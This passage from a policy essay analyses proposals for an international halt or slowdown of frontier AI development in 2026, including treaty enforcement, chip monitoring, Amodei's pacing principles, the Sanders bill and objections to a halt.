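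Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm done by the most dangerous kind of system, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Companies that built more limited tools would get legal protection. One country could adopt these rules without waiting for China. The chip features would take longer. Scher and colleagues think versions that could withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, so they would send inspectors first.

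### Whether a halt rests on the threat of attack

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a March 2023 article for Time magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. To enforce it, he wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban. He accepted that this carried some risk of nuclear war.

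MIRI's draft is more guarded. It starts enforcement with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions, then lets countries use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project. A military planner would reasonably take that to include bombing. Scher and colleagues also say that chips are easier to disable when they are gathered at declared sites.

A halt may therefore depend on the same threat of attack that makes an AGI race dangerous. But an attack under an agreed rule would differ from a strike by one country acting alone. A government would know in advance what was forbidden and could avoid an attack by complying, whereas under MAIM it must guess what its rivals will tolerate. The rule would also bind the attacker, so the target would have less reason to see the strike as a bid for dominance. Inspectors could check suspicions before anyone acted on them, and a violator would face many countries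 at once.

In the simple test for an attack, a working halt would keep π, the chance of ruin, low for everyone. If somebody broke the rule, fewer countries would side with the violator, which would lower the attacker's cost, C. The threat of attack would be more credible, but governments would probably have to carry it out less often.

These advantages are weakest in the most dangerous cases. A country that never signed the treaty would see a strike on its data centre as ordinary aggression, because it has agreed to nothing. The draft also denies non-members the chips and chip-making equipment that could lead to superintelligence. If China broke the rules, the council could not act against it without China's consent, so the United States would have to act alone or do nothing, much as it would without a treaty.

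The rule could also turn a small offence into grounds for war. Under the draft, enforcers would presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so they would not have to prove intent. A run of 10²⁴ operations on H100s would cost only about $1.4 million, if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed and rented for $2 an hour. Most people who broke a limit that costs so little to exceed would be trying to build a better product. A sensible agreement would specify beforehand that force is reserved for much larger violations.

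Treaties and inspections have not always prevented attacks, because a powerful country can ignore an agreed procedure or claim to be enforcing a rule when the other parties disagree. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, although Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspectors were visiting the site. In 2003 the United States and Britain cited UN resolutions to justify invading Iraq, although the Security Council had not approved the invasion and Iraq did not have the weapons of mass destruction they alleged.

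### The calls to slow down in 2026

Most of the public argument in 2026 was about slowing AI development. Employees of AI companies asked for this in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and Dario Amodei made a similar case in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted embedded evaluators, and he wanted democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI together. He also wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports.

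President Trump rejected the idea in late September, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later, he signed the voluntary accord with AI companies.

Some members of Congress wanted to go much further than Amodei. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the bill, but it had little chance in a Republican Congress. The bill also calls for international agreements to stop superintelligence abroad, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It was still in committee at the end of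 autumn, and Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

The pressure grew in November. Kahn describes a quiet panic among AI researchers after METR's estimate and the news that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then proposed pacing AI by its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard as picking from ten equally likely words.

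A limit on perplexity would account for gains from better training methods, which a limit on computing power does not. But it would probably leave out much of what post-training adds, which was a great deal for GPT-5. Developers would also have to measure perplexity on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists them:

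- companies would assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally
- independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones
- outside evaluators would work inside companies with the access of an employee
- a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor
- companies would have to meet safety thresholds before they advanced further.

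The waiting period would slow development most when AI was improving fastest. If each generation of models took 180 days to develop, a 90-day wait would cut the pace by a third. If automation had shortened development to 30 days, the same wait would cut the pace by three-quarters. These figures are upper limits, because the company could keep working with its older models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day trial version, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. By the same arithmetic, that would cut the pace by 7% if a generation took 180 days and by about a third if it took 30.

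Amodei still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this last point more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's best safety practices are still woefully inadequate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected in September that Amodei was asking for a slower race while winning it. That is a good reason to let somebody else set the pace, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe.

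The proposals have won little support so far. Casar answered that slowing down was not enough, and Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

The common objection that China would take the lead looks weaker than it did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The article concludes that limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. This supports a slowdown better than a complete American halt, because during a halt China could catch up by copying existing models and then continue alone.

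### Objections to a halt

**Cheating.** Anthropic has warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", Verdict reports. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100s, and police and inspectors could find smaller ones through sales records and informants. A hidden site with 5,000 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in six days. In a year it could do about 6 × 10²⁵, or 60 times the limit. That is still less than 1% of the largest run Colossus 2 could plausibly do in 100 days, so a cheat with one hidden site would need much better methods to reach today's frontier. Inspectors could tolerate some small-scale cheating as long as the ban on research held.

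**Lost benefits.** The loss from a halt might be enormous, even though the draft would let people keep using existing models and let developers build narrow systems for purposes such as medicine. If AGI would save 10 million lives a year, a 20-year delay would mean 200 million more deaths. About 8 billion people are alive, so the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 2.5 percentage points to save that many of them in expectation. Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% chance of extinction, so by their figure the halt would have to remove at least a quarter of the risk. They think it would remove far more, but a reader who expects safety research to make little progress without advanced models to study might doubt that it would remove even a quarter.

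The Internet Governance Project doubts the danger and has published research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful AI. If the project is right, a long halt would give up these benefits for very little added safety.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that without a halt, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This comparison favours the halt only if an aligned superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Their draft also gives two governments, one of them a one-party state, a veto over everyone else's AI. Adding members to the council would help but make it slower to act.

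**If the agreement collapsed, a sudden race could follow.** The draft leaves existing chips in place, so a country that withdrew could start training at once. At the speed assumed earlier, Colossus 2 could finish a run 7,600 times the legal limit in 100 days. The other side would know immediately, because the withdrawing country would have to expel the inspectors, but it would have about three months to choose between racing and attacking. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, which might take a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it to keep the benefits of current AI and make the agreement easier to accept. A compromise would be to stop adding to the stock of chips. If countries kept making them throughout a 20-year halt, a collapse would become more dangerous each year.

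### What would have to exist before the wait could end

Barnett and Scher concede that a halt is not a complete strategy. The draft suggests that the halt might end once alignment researchers had several years of success, scientists agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls were in place on misuse and the spread of dangerous models. A cautious project under worldwide monitoring would then build the AI.

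The first two conditions are awkward because researchers would have to prove their methods on models much weaker than the ones they worry about. The draft allows supervised exceptions to the limit, which could be used to raise it in steps. If the council raised the limit tenfold every two years, and only after the previous step had gone well, the largest permitted run would grow from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations in six years. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has described a similar approach, in which limits on AI's intelligence would rise as safety techniques improved. The council would also need to be able to go back a step, which is difficult once people have copied a model.

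Much of the institution could be built without AGI. Engineers could develop the hardware that SL5 requires and chips that report how people use them. Governments could decide who would command the project and who could dismiss its overseers. The institution could then practise on a model that everyone already had, so that a failure would do little harm. It could hire hackers to try to steal the weights, have a senior official give an improper order to see whether the staff refused, and shut down a training run without warning while inspectors from a rival country watched.

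The United States and China would both have to agree that the institution was ready. Either could refuse because it wanted time to catch up in research, or because it expected the other to dominate the new project. They would find it easier to agree on the tests for readiness before the halt began, when neither knew which of them a delay would favour.
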